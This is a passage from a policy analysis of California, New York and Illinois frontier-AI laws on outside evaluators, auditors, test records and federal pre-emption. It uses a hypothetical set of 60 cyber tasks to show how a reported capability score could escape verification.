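The committee's case for the audit relied largely on the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Newsom had commissioned the report after vetoing SB 1047, and its lead authors were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The committee quoted its argument that transparency can reveal only what developers know, and that developers alone do not fully understand their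 technology's risks. Outside evaluation can draw on thousands of people willing to test models, who have more varied backgrounds than a company's staff and no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

The report also cites energy companies, whose own simulations had predicted serious long-term harm, and argues that independent assessment might have given policymakers reliable evidence of it sooner. It predicts some benefits for developers too. Verified safety claims could reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits, and companies would compete to be safer if everyone could see who was falling behind. The committee added that developers should not assess themselves, just as students do not grade their own exams.

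These are good arguments for outside testing but weaker ones for the audit clause. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has commercial and contractual ties to it, and one firm checking compliance each year does not bring in thousands of testers with varied backgrounds. The report's reasoning better supports something like the EU Code's free access for researchers after release. The exam comparison is a better argument for the audit, although this auditor would mainly have checked whether the developer followed the rules.

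The main argument against the audit was that too few people could do it. The California Report acknowledged that commenters on its draft had called outside evaluation immature and lacking in agreed standards, and had noted that evaluators struggle to get access to models. The committee replied that a four-year delay would give the market time to grow, and that governments can properly create demand for a useful service. This was a good argument, since firms are unlikely to train many auditors for work that no law or customer requires. Evaluators' lack of access is also a weak reason to reject a law that would have given auditors access to records.

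Cost and confidentiality were more general concerns. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, told the committee that detailed safety protocols would divert resources from innovation. That argument applies more to small companies than to those the audit covers, and the committee's amendments limited the bill to developers with revenue above $100 million. Trade secrets were a more serious problem for public reports than for a confidential audit.

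Anthropic supported the bill in September, after the audit clause had been removed. In a letter quoted by the committee, it said it preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also warned that without a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Auditing a company against its own protocol would hardly have been a technical mandate, so Anthropic's preference is a weak argument against the clause.

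The audit clause stayed in the bill for about seven weeks. The version of 5 September 2025 omitted it, and the committee listed the omission first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The committee did not say which opponents had objected to the audits or why. The same changes raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and reduced the highest penalty. Illinois has since adopted its own yearly audit.

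### SB 813: state-designated verifiers

SB 813 returns to outside assessment but does not require it. The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in choosing the assessment methods. A January 2026 version would have created a new state commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), but the final act assigns the work to the existing agency.

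No developer has to hire a verifier, because under section 8898.4 an assessment or audit is not a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in the state. The act establishes a way of approving evaluators, and an evaluation takes place only if a company wants one. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the system a "voluntary flexible framework". He overstates what it does when he adds that it puts into law one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel by establishing third-party evaluations.

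A company might want an audit because a good one could help it show in a lawsuit that it had been careful. If someone claims that a model caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Because this benefit depends on the audit having taken place, a company has little reason to pay for a full rerun of its tests if a cheaper document review under a recognised standard would also count.

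#### Who can be a verifier

An applicant must show its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The applicant may take payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

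SB 813's independence test closely resembles the EU Code's, except on financial ties. The Code rules out financial dependence on the developer, while SB 813 only requires verifiers to ensure that financial relationships do not affect their judgment. A small firm that earns most of its income from one AI company would have a better chance of qualifying in California, if it could show that it has safeguards to protect its judgment.

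The act is less clear on whether an organisation that only tests models can qualify. It defines a verifier as a type of "AI auditor", and an AI auditor as someone who audits the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That definition alone would exclude a group that runs hacking tasks but does not audit compliance. But under section 8898.4, a verifier need not audit legal compliance to register with the agency. The agency should follow section 8898.4, because the organisations best able to reproduce a capability score are often testers, not compliance firms.

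#### What access a verifier gets

SB 813 gives verifiers no right to access a model, any particular version of it, or test records, and it sets no minimum time. The developer decides all of this when it negotiates the contract. The criteria refer to assessing a model "in operation", which suggests the legislators were thinking mainly of models already in use, but nothing in the act prevents an assessment before release.

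The agency could still improve access through professional standards. It must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers who fail to follow appropriate standards. A standard could, for example, bar verifiers from endorsing a helpful-only model's score when they have tested only the released version. A verifier that broke this rule would risk losing its designation. However, a developer that disliked the standard could choose not to hire a verifier.

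#### What verifiers must disclose, and when

Each verifier must report annually to the agency and the Legislature, summarising its standards and methods, describing changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence, and updating its application. The verifier need not name the models it assessed or give any results, and it may redact the report on the same grounds that SB 53 allows developers. The public may learn from the report how a verifier tests models in general, but not whether it confirmed a particular score.

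The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and criteria. The act sets no date for the first designation. A verifier's first yearly report is due no sooner than 12 months after its designation, so if the agency takes until that deadline, no report will be due before 2029. By then, some models released in 2026 may no longer be available to test.

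### AB 1405: a register of auditors

AB 1405, the companion law to SB 813, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178 of the year's statutes. Omidyar Network's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence* (2026), a letter of support from a philanthropic investment group, describes the two bills as complementary.

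The idea of regulating AI auditors is older than SB 53. The April 2025 version of AB 1405 would have had auditors enroll through the Government Operations Agency and set minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). In July 2025, the Assembly's privacy committee mentioned AB 1405 as one of several bills that faced the same doubts about the immature auditing market as SB 53's audit clause.

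With the clause gone, SB 53 requires no audit for the register to regulate. The register may help companies find suitable auditors and discourage auditors from making claims they can't support, but being listed does not give an auditor access to a developer's test records. If California later brings back a yearly audit, the argument that nobody is qualified to do it will be weaker, which may be the most important effect of the two 2026 laws.

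### The 60 cyber tasks in California

Suppose the developer is large enough for all of SB 53 to apply, and the model attacks the practice systems without human help, so the test concerns catastrophic risk as the act defines it. Under its framework, the developer will add safeguards if the model solves 24 or more tasks. Its system card reports that the model solved 18 and that "external experts supported our cyber testing".

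Document review lets a reader compare the company's score with the threshold and confirm that the company drew the right conclusion from it, but it doesn't show what the experts did.

Now suppose the experts were a testing firm that had the helpful-only version for two weeks. The firm improved the prompts, and the model solved 27 of the same 60 tasks. This independent evaluation suggests the model is above the company's threshold, though it does not prove the score of 18 wrong. The company believes the new prompts gave away part of the solutions, and it leaves the result out of the system card.

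If the framework did not provide for the firm's test, no clause of SB 53 plainly requires the company to publish the 27. The Attorney General could argue that reporting only the 18 was misleading, and the company would reply that it had honest and reasonable doubts about the prompts. The transcripts would help settle the dispute by showing whether the prompts contained hints. But the firm's contract may forbid it from handing them over voluntarily, and the act does not protect the firm if it does. Under the July 2025 version, if the test was part of the company's protocol, the company would have had to publish the firm's result, the length of the firm's access, and any limits on what the firm could disclose.

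The company could also hire a state-designated verifier once the agency has approved some. Under a thorough contract, the company would supply everything needed to reproduce the test, and the verifier would rerun the 60 tasks. Under a cheaper one, the verifier would read the company's test report and confirm that staff had compared the result with the threshold, as the framework required. SB 813 allows the same verifier to do either, so a statement that a state-designated verifier assessed the model is not enough to tell readers which contract the company signed.

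## New York: the RAISE Act and records of safety tests

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large frontier developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but gives no outsider a right to test a model. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for other people to repeat them. Lawmakers removed that duty in March 2026.

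### What the law requires from 2027

The current text comes from the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which replaced the entire 2025 version. Section 1421 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that "describes in detail" how it "handles" several matters. One is "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of safeguards. SB 53 requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" this. A vague statement such as "we may consult outside experts" is therefore riskier in New York, because it gives almost no detail. But a company that uses no outside evaluators could presumably comply by describing its internal process at length and stating that nobody else takes part.

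The rule for transparency reports uses California's wording. The developer must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and may again report that none were.

The RAISE Act and California's SB 53 differ more on enforcement. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's limit is $1 million for every violation. SB 53 protects certain staff who report violations, but the RAISE Act does not protect employees who do so. Under the New York law, a tester who knows that a published score is wrong and reports it would have to rely on other laws for protection.

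A new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will supervise developers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 72 hours. Large developers must also send it the same regular summaries about internal use of their models that California requires. The office must consider passing these reports and summaries to the Attorney General. The Act does not expressly empower the office to demand the test records behind a summary or to run its own tests on a model.

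### Registration and future rules

Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a "current disclosure statement" on file with the office. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner. Failing to file, or failing to correct false information, can cost $1,000 a day. Developers also share the office's running costs, and this money could help it pay for technical staff.

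None of the listed items concerns testing, but the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". The office could use this clause to ask which organisations tested a model, which version they had and for how long. A developer might object that a registration form is meant to identify the company, but the wording is broad and the questions would take little effort to answer.

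Section 1429 allows the office to make rules to implement the Act and to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency. The section's examples include information after an incident and the delivery of frameworks to the office, but the list is not exhaustive, so the office could plausibly require developers to publish the terms on which an evaluator worked, including any limits on what the evaluator could disclose.

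A rule requiring developers to keep records detailed enough to repeat their tests would be harder to defend, because the legislature has just repealed such a requirement. A rule requiring developers to let an evaluator run the model would be even harder to defend, because running a model is neither reporting nor publication, and no other provision of the Act gives evaluators access that the office could claim to be implementing. Requiring that access would probably take a new law, which the office can recommend in its yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders, starting in 2028.

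The only document the Act expressly requires the office to publish is a list of the large developers that have filed statements. The Act is not yet in effect, so neither the list nor the first yearly report is due.

### The clauses that disappeared

The first version of the bill, from March 2025, was much stricter than the law that resulted.

| Subject | March 2025 draft | Version passed in June 2025 | Law from 2027 |
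|---|---|---|---|
| Test records | Detailed enough for third parties to repeat the procedure | The same, for assessments required by the Act or the developer's safety protocol | No provision |
| Independent audit | Every year, with a published report | No provision | No provision |
| Documents the state can request | Unredacted safety protocol and audit report | Safety protocol, redacted only as federal law requires | No provision |
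| Staff and contractors who warn the state of serious risks | Protected | No provision | No provision |
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Banned | No provision |
| Highest penalty, first violation and later ones | 5% and 15% of the cost of computing used in training | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version passed in June, required developers to record information on "the specific tests and test results" they used, with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" (section 1421(1)(d)). They had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

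The March draft, the New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*, would have required each large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the same section. The auditor would have seen unredacted materials as necessary. The draft would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who assessed critical risks for a developer. A developer could not have used a confidentiality agreement to stop an evaluator working under contract from warning the Attorney General about an unreasonable risk.

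MultiState's *The RAISE Act* reports that Assembly member Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, listed third-party review of a company's safety plan among the bill's four main duties and called them "the bare minimum that New Yorkers expect". The New York State Senate's first amended text, which Open States dates to 3 June 2025, still required the audit. A second amended text six days later omitted it, along with the protections for staff and contractors.

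Both ideas had appeared in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. The bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to have a yearly independent audit of compliance from 2026. Inside Global Tech reported that they would also have had to keep their tests and results for as long as the model was available, plus five years. The bill's official summary mentions access only for the Attorney General, and only to the safety protocol and the auditor's report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore seems too optimistic in *Guide to SB 1047*, where he took the record-keeping rule to mean that "we also get to examine and replicate the safety test results".

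### Why New York removed them

The bill texts do not explain why lawmakers removed the audit requirement in June 2025. The record clause remained until Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with lawmakers. She signed the original Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

New York most likely dropped the clause to match California's SB 53, which has no record clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the amendment that way in its title. The findings at the start of S.8828 call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" but do not mention test records. Making compliance cheaper through similar laws in two states is a reasonable aim, but it does not show that keeping the records would have been harmful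 or too expensive.

Newsom objected to how much SB 1047 covered. He wrote that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large AI systems, as News From The States reported. A duty to document tests for catastrophic risks would affect few basic functions, so his objection doesn't settle whether to require one.

The record clause may briefly have been binding. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the original version as in force from 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it and eight days before she signed the amendment. A company that released a frontier model in that period would have had a formal duty to keep the records, though it seems very unlikely that the state would have enforced a duty it was about to repeal.

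### What a record clause can achieve

A developer that tested its model on 60 private practice systems would have had to keep the systems themselves or the code that creates them, because nobody can rebuild them from a few paragraphs of description. A developer could have argued that the clause required only "information on" the tests, not the tasks and code themselves. That argument might hold for a public benchmark, where its name and the settings could be enough.

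The clause had gaps even as a rule about records. It covered results "used in" an assessment, so a developer could have claimed that it did not have to keep runs it left out. "Test results" could mean the final score or the transcript of every attempt, and repeating a procedure does not require old transcripts. The developer also had to make the record only "as and when reasonably possible", which it might have used to excuse leaving out an outside firm's test tasks.

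More seriously, the clause did not require developers to keep the version of the model they had tested. Storing a copy costs little compared with training a frontier model, though the developer would have to keep it secure for years.

The clause also gave no one a right to see the records. The phrase "third parties" only set how detailed the records had to be. The Attorney General and the state's emergency services division could request the safety protocol, which had to describe the testing procedure in detail, but the Act did not extend this right to the records. Outside researchers could read only the published protocol, with redactions.

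Even so, the records would have been useful. If the state sued over a misleading score, the developer would be more likely to have records that a court could order it to produce. A developer that wanted an outside evaluator to repeat its test could hand over existing records instead of assembling them in the weeks before a launch. Writing instructions for a stranger also tends to expose mistakes. If a later law gave evaluators access, they could start with models released years earlier, provided the developers had kept those models.

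The risk of theft is one objection to keeping detailed records of biological or cyber tests, and a good reason to store them securely. But developers already hold this material to run the tests, and the clause did not require them to publish it. The extra work would also have been modest for signatories of the EU Code, who must be able to show that their evaluations are reproducible.

A more serious concern is that a duty to keep records could discourage testing, since every test would create paperwork and possible evidence for a lawsuit. The June version reduced this problem by covering only assessments that the Act or the developer's own protocol required, so staff could still experiment freely. But this created a loophole, because a developer could avoid keeping records of an awkward test by leaving it out of the protocol.

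The record clause would have worked better with the audit in the March draft. The auditor would have had to check compliance with the whole section, including whether the records were detailed enough. The auditor could have asked an engineer who had not worked on the test to set up a few practice systems using only the records, then run the marking program on answers known to be right or wrong. This would have revealed missing instructions and broken tasks without any access to the model.

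### The 60 cyber tasks, with and without the records

From 2027, a developer that reports a score of 18 out of 60 can publish much the same system card in New York as in California, and readers will be no better able to check the score. If the supervising office asks for details in the disclosure statement, it may learn that an outside firm had access to only the released version for only five days. The public would learn this only if the office released it or required the developer to publish it.

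Under the June 2025 version, the developer would also have had a file with everything needed to set up the test again, but it could lawfully have refused to show it to a university group. The Attorney General might have obtained the file in a lawsuit and given it to an expert, who could have installed the practice systems and tested the marking program. If the program rejected correct answers on four of the tasks the developer had counted as unsolved, the true score could be anywhere from 18 to 22.

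To narrow that range, the expert would need the original transcripts or another 900 hours with the helpful-only version, and the clause guaranteed neither. If the developer had deleted that version, the expert could still run the test on its successor, but a score of 31 for the newer model would not show whether the older one had solved 18.

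## Illinois: the yearly independent audit under SB 315

Illinois adopted the kind of yearly audit that lawmakers in California and New York had removed from their bills. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it became Public Act 104-0538. From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent firm to check its compliance. Illinois also copied California's two weak provisions on outside evaluators, so a developer can still report that no outsider tested its model. Under the three state laws, the auditor is therefore the only private outsider a developer must give access to.

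### When audits start and who may do them

In the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the duty to hire an auditor begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Whether a company qualifies depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that already has a frontier model and first earns more than $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, and its duty would begin on 1 April.

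The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit and does not specify the period the first one must cover. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that week would have little record of compliance to examine. An auditor hired late in the year would have more, but the public might not see a report until 2029.

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The firm does not need to have tested a model, so an accounting firm that has used a few AI safety specialists as consultants could probably qualify. The developer chooses the auditor and does not need state approval for the choice. California's new register of AI auditors may help developers find candidates, but Illinois does not require auditors to be on it.

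Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", though owning shares is an obvious example. The audit fee can't be one, because the Act allows it, and the prospect of being hired again next year probably isn't one either. An auditor that earned 60% of its income from one developer might therefore be eligible in Illinois, although it would hardly count as financially independent under the EU Code.

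The Act also lets the same firm audit a developer year after year. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which may impose stricter rules on independence. They must also disclose any conflicts of interest among their staff.

### What the auditor checks

Law firms disagree about the scope of the audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit covers compliance with the whole Act, as do Cooley (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* limits it to the "framework requirements", and Wilson Sonsini uses nearly the same words. Akerman mostly presents it as a check on whether developers follow their own safety policies. DLA Piper (2026) refers to audits of AI models.

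The statute requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10. Section 10 is headed "Frontier AI framework", which probably explains the narrower summaries, but it also contains several other duties.

| Duty | Section | Covered by the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Publish, implement and comply with a framework, and review it yearly | 10(a) and (b) | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report for each new model | 10(c) | Yes |
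| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 10(e) | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | 10(f) | Yes |
| Explain redactions and keep the unredacted information | 10(g) | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | 15 | No |
| File a disclosure statement | 18 | No |
| Protect employees who report dangers or violations | 20 | No |

The best argument that the audit covers the whole Act comes from section 17, which lets federal rules stand in for the Illinois ones if they require audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting, with requirements substantially equivalent to those in the Act. Its drafters may have thought that the Illinois audit covered incident reporting too. However, the audit clause uses "this Section" for the scope of the audit and "this Act" for the documents the auditor may see, so the difference looks deliberate.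 The choice between the two readings also matters less than it seems to, because the company's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor checks whether the company follows the framework.

An audit limited to the developer's own framework would miss the ban on false statements, the duty most relevant to a reported score. A system card's score for autonomous hacking is arguably a statement about catastrophic risk, so an auditor of section 10 has to consider whether it is materially false or misleading. As in California, honest and reasonable statements are exempt. An auditor could therefore find that the company complied without working out the correct score, if the company's staff honestly believed the reported score and had reasonable grounds for it.

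SB 315 also separates this audit from a capability evaluation. The transparency report must summarise the involvement of "third-party evaluators", and the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Other people do that evaluation work, or the same people do it under a separate contract. The auditor judges compliance, mostly with standards that the developer wrote for itself. If a developer promises to test for cyber risk "where appropriate", its auditor has almost nothing to check. Illinois does not require auditors to point out passages too vague to judge, as the audit clause that California dropped would have done.

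Illinois added a requirement that developers provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This format makes it easier to compare many companies' reports, but software can't confirm a score from a summary any better than a person can.

### What the auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The unredacted versions alone won't help the auditor much in checking a test score, because a two-page summary of a cyber test is still only a summary once the redactions are removed.

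The argument for including test records is strong. If a company promises in its framework to make five attempts at each task with the helpful-only version, the auditor needs evidence beyond management's word that it did so. The list of materials is also expressly open-ended.

Access to transcripts is less certain. A developer could argue that the auditor does not reasonably need to read what the model did, because a log of each attempt's date, model version and outcome is enough to prove that the test took place. That argument is reasonable if the framework promises only a number of attempts. It fails if the framework also promises that staff will check failed attempts for refusals or broken equipment, because the log won't show whether they did this properly. The auditor also needs at least a sample of transcripts to judge whether the company had reasonable grounds for its published score.

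The Act probably doesn't entitle the auditor to use the model. It uses "frontier model" wherever it means the model, and the restrictions it allows on auditors, such as limits on copying and note-taking, are designed for documents. The auditor's report must describe "the information reviewed", with no mention of tests. Someone could still argue for a right to use the model, because "materials" is a broad word and running the model is sometimes the only way to settle whether a statement about it is true. A developer may also offer access voluntarily, and as in California, this would not count as deploying the model.

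The developer may make auditors work on its premises, restrict their notes and copies, and require confidentiality to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Latham & Watkins suggest adapting the procedures companies already use for outside access to model weights and for red-teaming. Working on site is a sensible precaution for a biological test, but a complete ban on notes would be harder to justify because an auditor can't compare 300 transcripts from memory. The developer must still give auditors access when it imposes security rules.

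The Act has no procedure for settling disputes between the developer and the auditor over which materials are necessary. The auditor's best leverage is the report, which must describe the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed. An auditor who asked for transcripts and received only a log can say so in the report. The Attorney General could also argue that an audit done without the necessary materials does not satisfy the Act.

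### What the report must contain, and who gets it

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and any recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the responsibility and authority to ensure compliance;
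- the names of the people involved in the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the firm manages conflicts;
- the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

These items don't include a capability score or an opinion on one. An auditor could add such an opinion, but the Act doesn't require it.

After receiving the auditor's report, the developer has 30 days to post a redacted copy on its website, along with a short summary of the findings. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Because the deadline is counted from the report's delivery rather than a model's release, a finding about a test in March could appear the following winter.

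The developer may redact the report on the same grounds as in California, including trade secrets and public safety, and must again justify each redaction. It could redact the design of a private hacking task, for example. It should not be able to redact a finding that it made two attempts where it had promised five, because embarrassment does not make a finding a trade secret.

The Act does not clearly give officials more information than the public gets. The Attorney General and the emergency agency can request the report, but they too get a redacted version. The Act also exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if officials obtain them. The drafters evidently expected officials to obtain these documents sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit, but did not give them a right to demand them.

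The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as "a frontier model" is deployed, plus five years. A company that always has a frontier model on the market might therefore have to keep every report indefinitely. The Act does not require it to keep the transcripts, the test tasks or the version of the model it tested, but a company that deleted them would struggle to show that it had followed its framework. Cooley advises companies preparing for audits to review how they document evaluations and safety tests.

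The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit done, failing to publish the report, making a prohibited false statement and breaking the company's own framework. The conduct described in an unfavourable report may be a violation, but the report itself is not. Cooley warns that audit reports could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits. Some developers may therefore follow Levi and colleagues' suggestion to hold a trial audit before the duty begins, when the publication rule would not apply and they could fix problems privately.

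### What an audit of the 60 cyber tasks could find

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to run its 60 cyber tasks on the helpful-only version, with five attempts at each, and to add safeguards if the model solves 24 or more. The developer runs the test in March 2028 and reports 18 solved tasks, or 30%. In November, an auditor finds a log of 300 attempts on the helpful-only version, a result of 18, and a signed record comparing that result with the threshold. The auditor reports that the developer substantially complied.

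Every statement in that report can be true even if the 30% figure is wrong. For example, the marking program may have rejected correct answers on seven tasks, in which case the model actually solved 25 and crossed the threshold. The error would not appear in the log, but an auditor who read the transcripts of failed attempts might notice it.

The right conclusion for the auditor is then not obvious, because it depends on the framework's wording. If the framework commits the company to act when its test reports 24 solved tasks, the company kept its promise. If it commits the company to act when the model *can solve* 24, the company failed to add safeguards it had promised, and the auditor should treat this as a material deviation. The published score was misleading, but if staff had good reason to trust the marking program, the good-faith exemption would apply. In either case, the auditor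 could describe the untested marking program as a weakness in the company's internal controls.

The audit is better at detecting broken promises. If the company made only two attempts at 20 of the tasks, the auditor could see this in the log and would have to report the deviation if it was material. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to determine what the score would have been with all five attempts, and the auditor could not do so without the model, the tasks and the computing time.

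Poor elicitation could also escape criticism. Suppose a model solved only 18 tasks because the company's prompts were clumsy, when a skilled attacker could have got it to solve 30. If the company had promised nothing about prompt quality in its framework, it would still have run the test as promised. A newspaper might nevertheless report that an independent auditor had approved the model's safety tests.

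### Whether qualified auditors exist

SB 315 passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to Akerman's analysis, which also collects the main objections. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued that the state had not yet established the standards or qualified evaluators that the law depends on. It wanted Illinois to follow Virginia and Connecticut, which had told state agencies to study whether independent verification was feasible before requiring it. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The head of Chamber of Progress complained that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors".

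Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that an auditing industry was developing and included large international accounting firms. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout, which suggests that they consider the audit feasible, though they may also expect it to be undemanding.

Akerman agrees with the critics that the market is immature and has no widely recognised certification or licensing. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of candidates at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. An accounting firm could meet the competence rule by hiring specialists, but one with only two will have trouble checking cyber, biological and loss-of-control tests in the same year.

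The shortage is a better reason to delay the audits than to reject the law, and Illinois allowed almost 18 months between the signing and the first audits. Akerman estimates that the law covers perhaps a dozen companies, so the state doesn't need hundreds of audit firms. Didech's answer of using accounting firms is also more convincing for this audit than for a capability evaluation, because comparing a company's records with its written promises is close to what auditors already do, unlike building and running 60 practice systems.

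The lack of standards is a more serious objection. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company that skipped one of 30 promised tests had "substantially complied". In December 2026, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He suggested using bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The Illinois Act partly addresses his concern, since the audit measures compliance with section 10. But it does not specify how many records auditors should sample or how serious a lapse must be to count as noncompliance. A standards body could set both without any change to the Act.

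### The equivalence clause

Section 17 lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois rules if the state's emergency agency has designated it. The federal document must contain incident-reporting rules at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and require equivalent independent audits. Morrison Foerster points out that the corresponding clauses in the California and New York laws have no audit condition.

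A developer that wants to use the clause must declare this to the agency. It then complies with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates Illinois law. Akerman notes that Illinois could therefore enforce federal requirements that the federal government chooses not to enforce.

The clause covers only federal rules, so a company can't avoid the Illinois audit by following the EU Code or by hiring a state-designated verifier in California, though it could reuse much of the paperwork. Existing federal policy seems unlikely to qualify. According to Latham & Watkins, President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. The firm expects that a federal framework would have to go further and include audits.

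### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

A federal law could also abolish the Illinois audit without replacing it. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. Congress has so far declined to pre-empt state AI laws in general. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

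The administration then tried other methods. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can pre-empt state law this way.

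Pressure can stop or change state AI legislation even without a court ruling. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told a Utah senator in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there, and the bill died in the state senate. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. Illinois looks less likely to back down, because its bill passed almost unanimously and two leading developers supported it. But Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement may make the Illinois law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the California and New York laws, which the federal government had not challenged by July.

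A lawsuit could also claim that the Act unlawfully compels companies to speak, is too vague, or burdens interstate commerce. Akerman considers these the three likeliest challenges but thinks the Act has solid defenses against them. On the free-speech claim, a court could find that the Act requires companies to disclose their procedures and audit findings, not to take a position in a political controversy. The vagueness claim would probably be strongest against phrases such as "meaningful human oversight", though courts tolerate vague terms more in civil regulation than in criminal law.

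The bill most relevant to the audit is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. Illinois could argue that its law isn't new, since Pritzker signed it 17 days before the bill was introduced. But the sponsors seem to have meant the bill to cover it, since Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

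The bill would replace them with assessments by licensed verification organisations, which, according to BillTrack50, would judge whether the frameworks of "very large frontier developers" adequately mitigate catastrophic risks. These organisations could criticise a weak framework, whereas an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its existing one. The federal check would cover fewer companies, however, because it would apply only to developers with higher revenue and spending.

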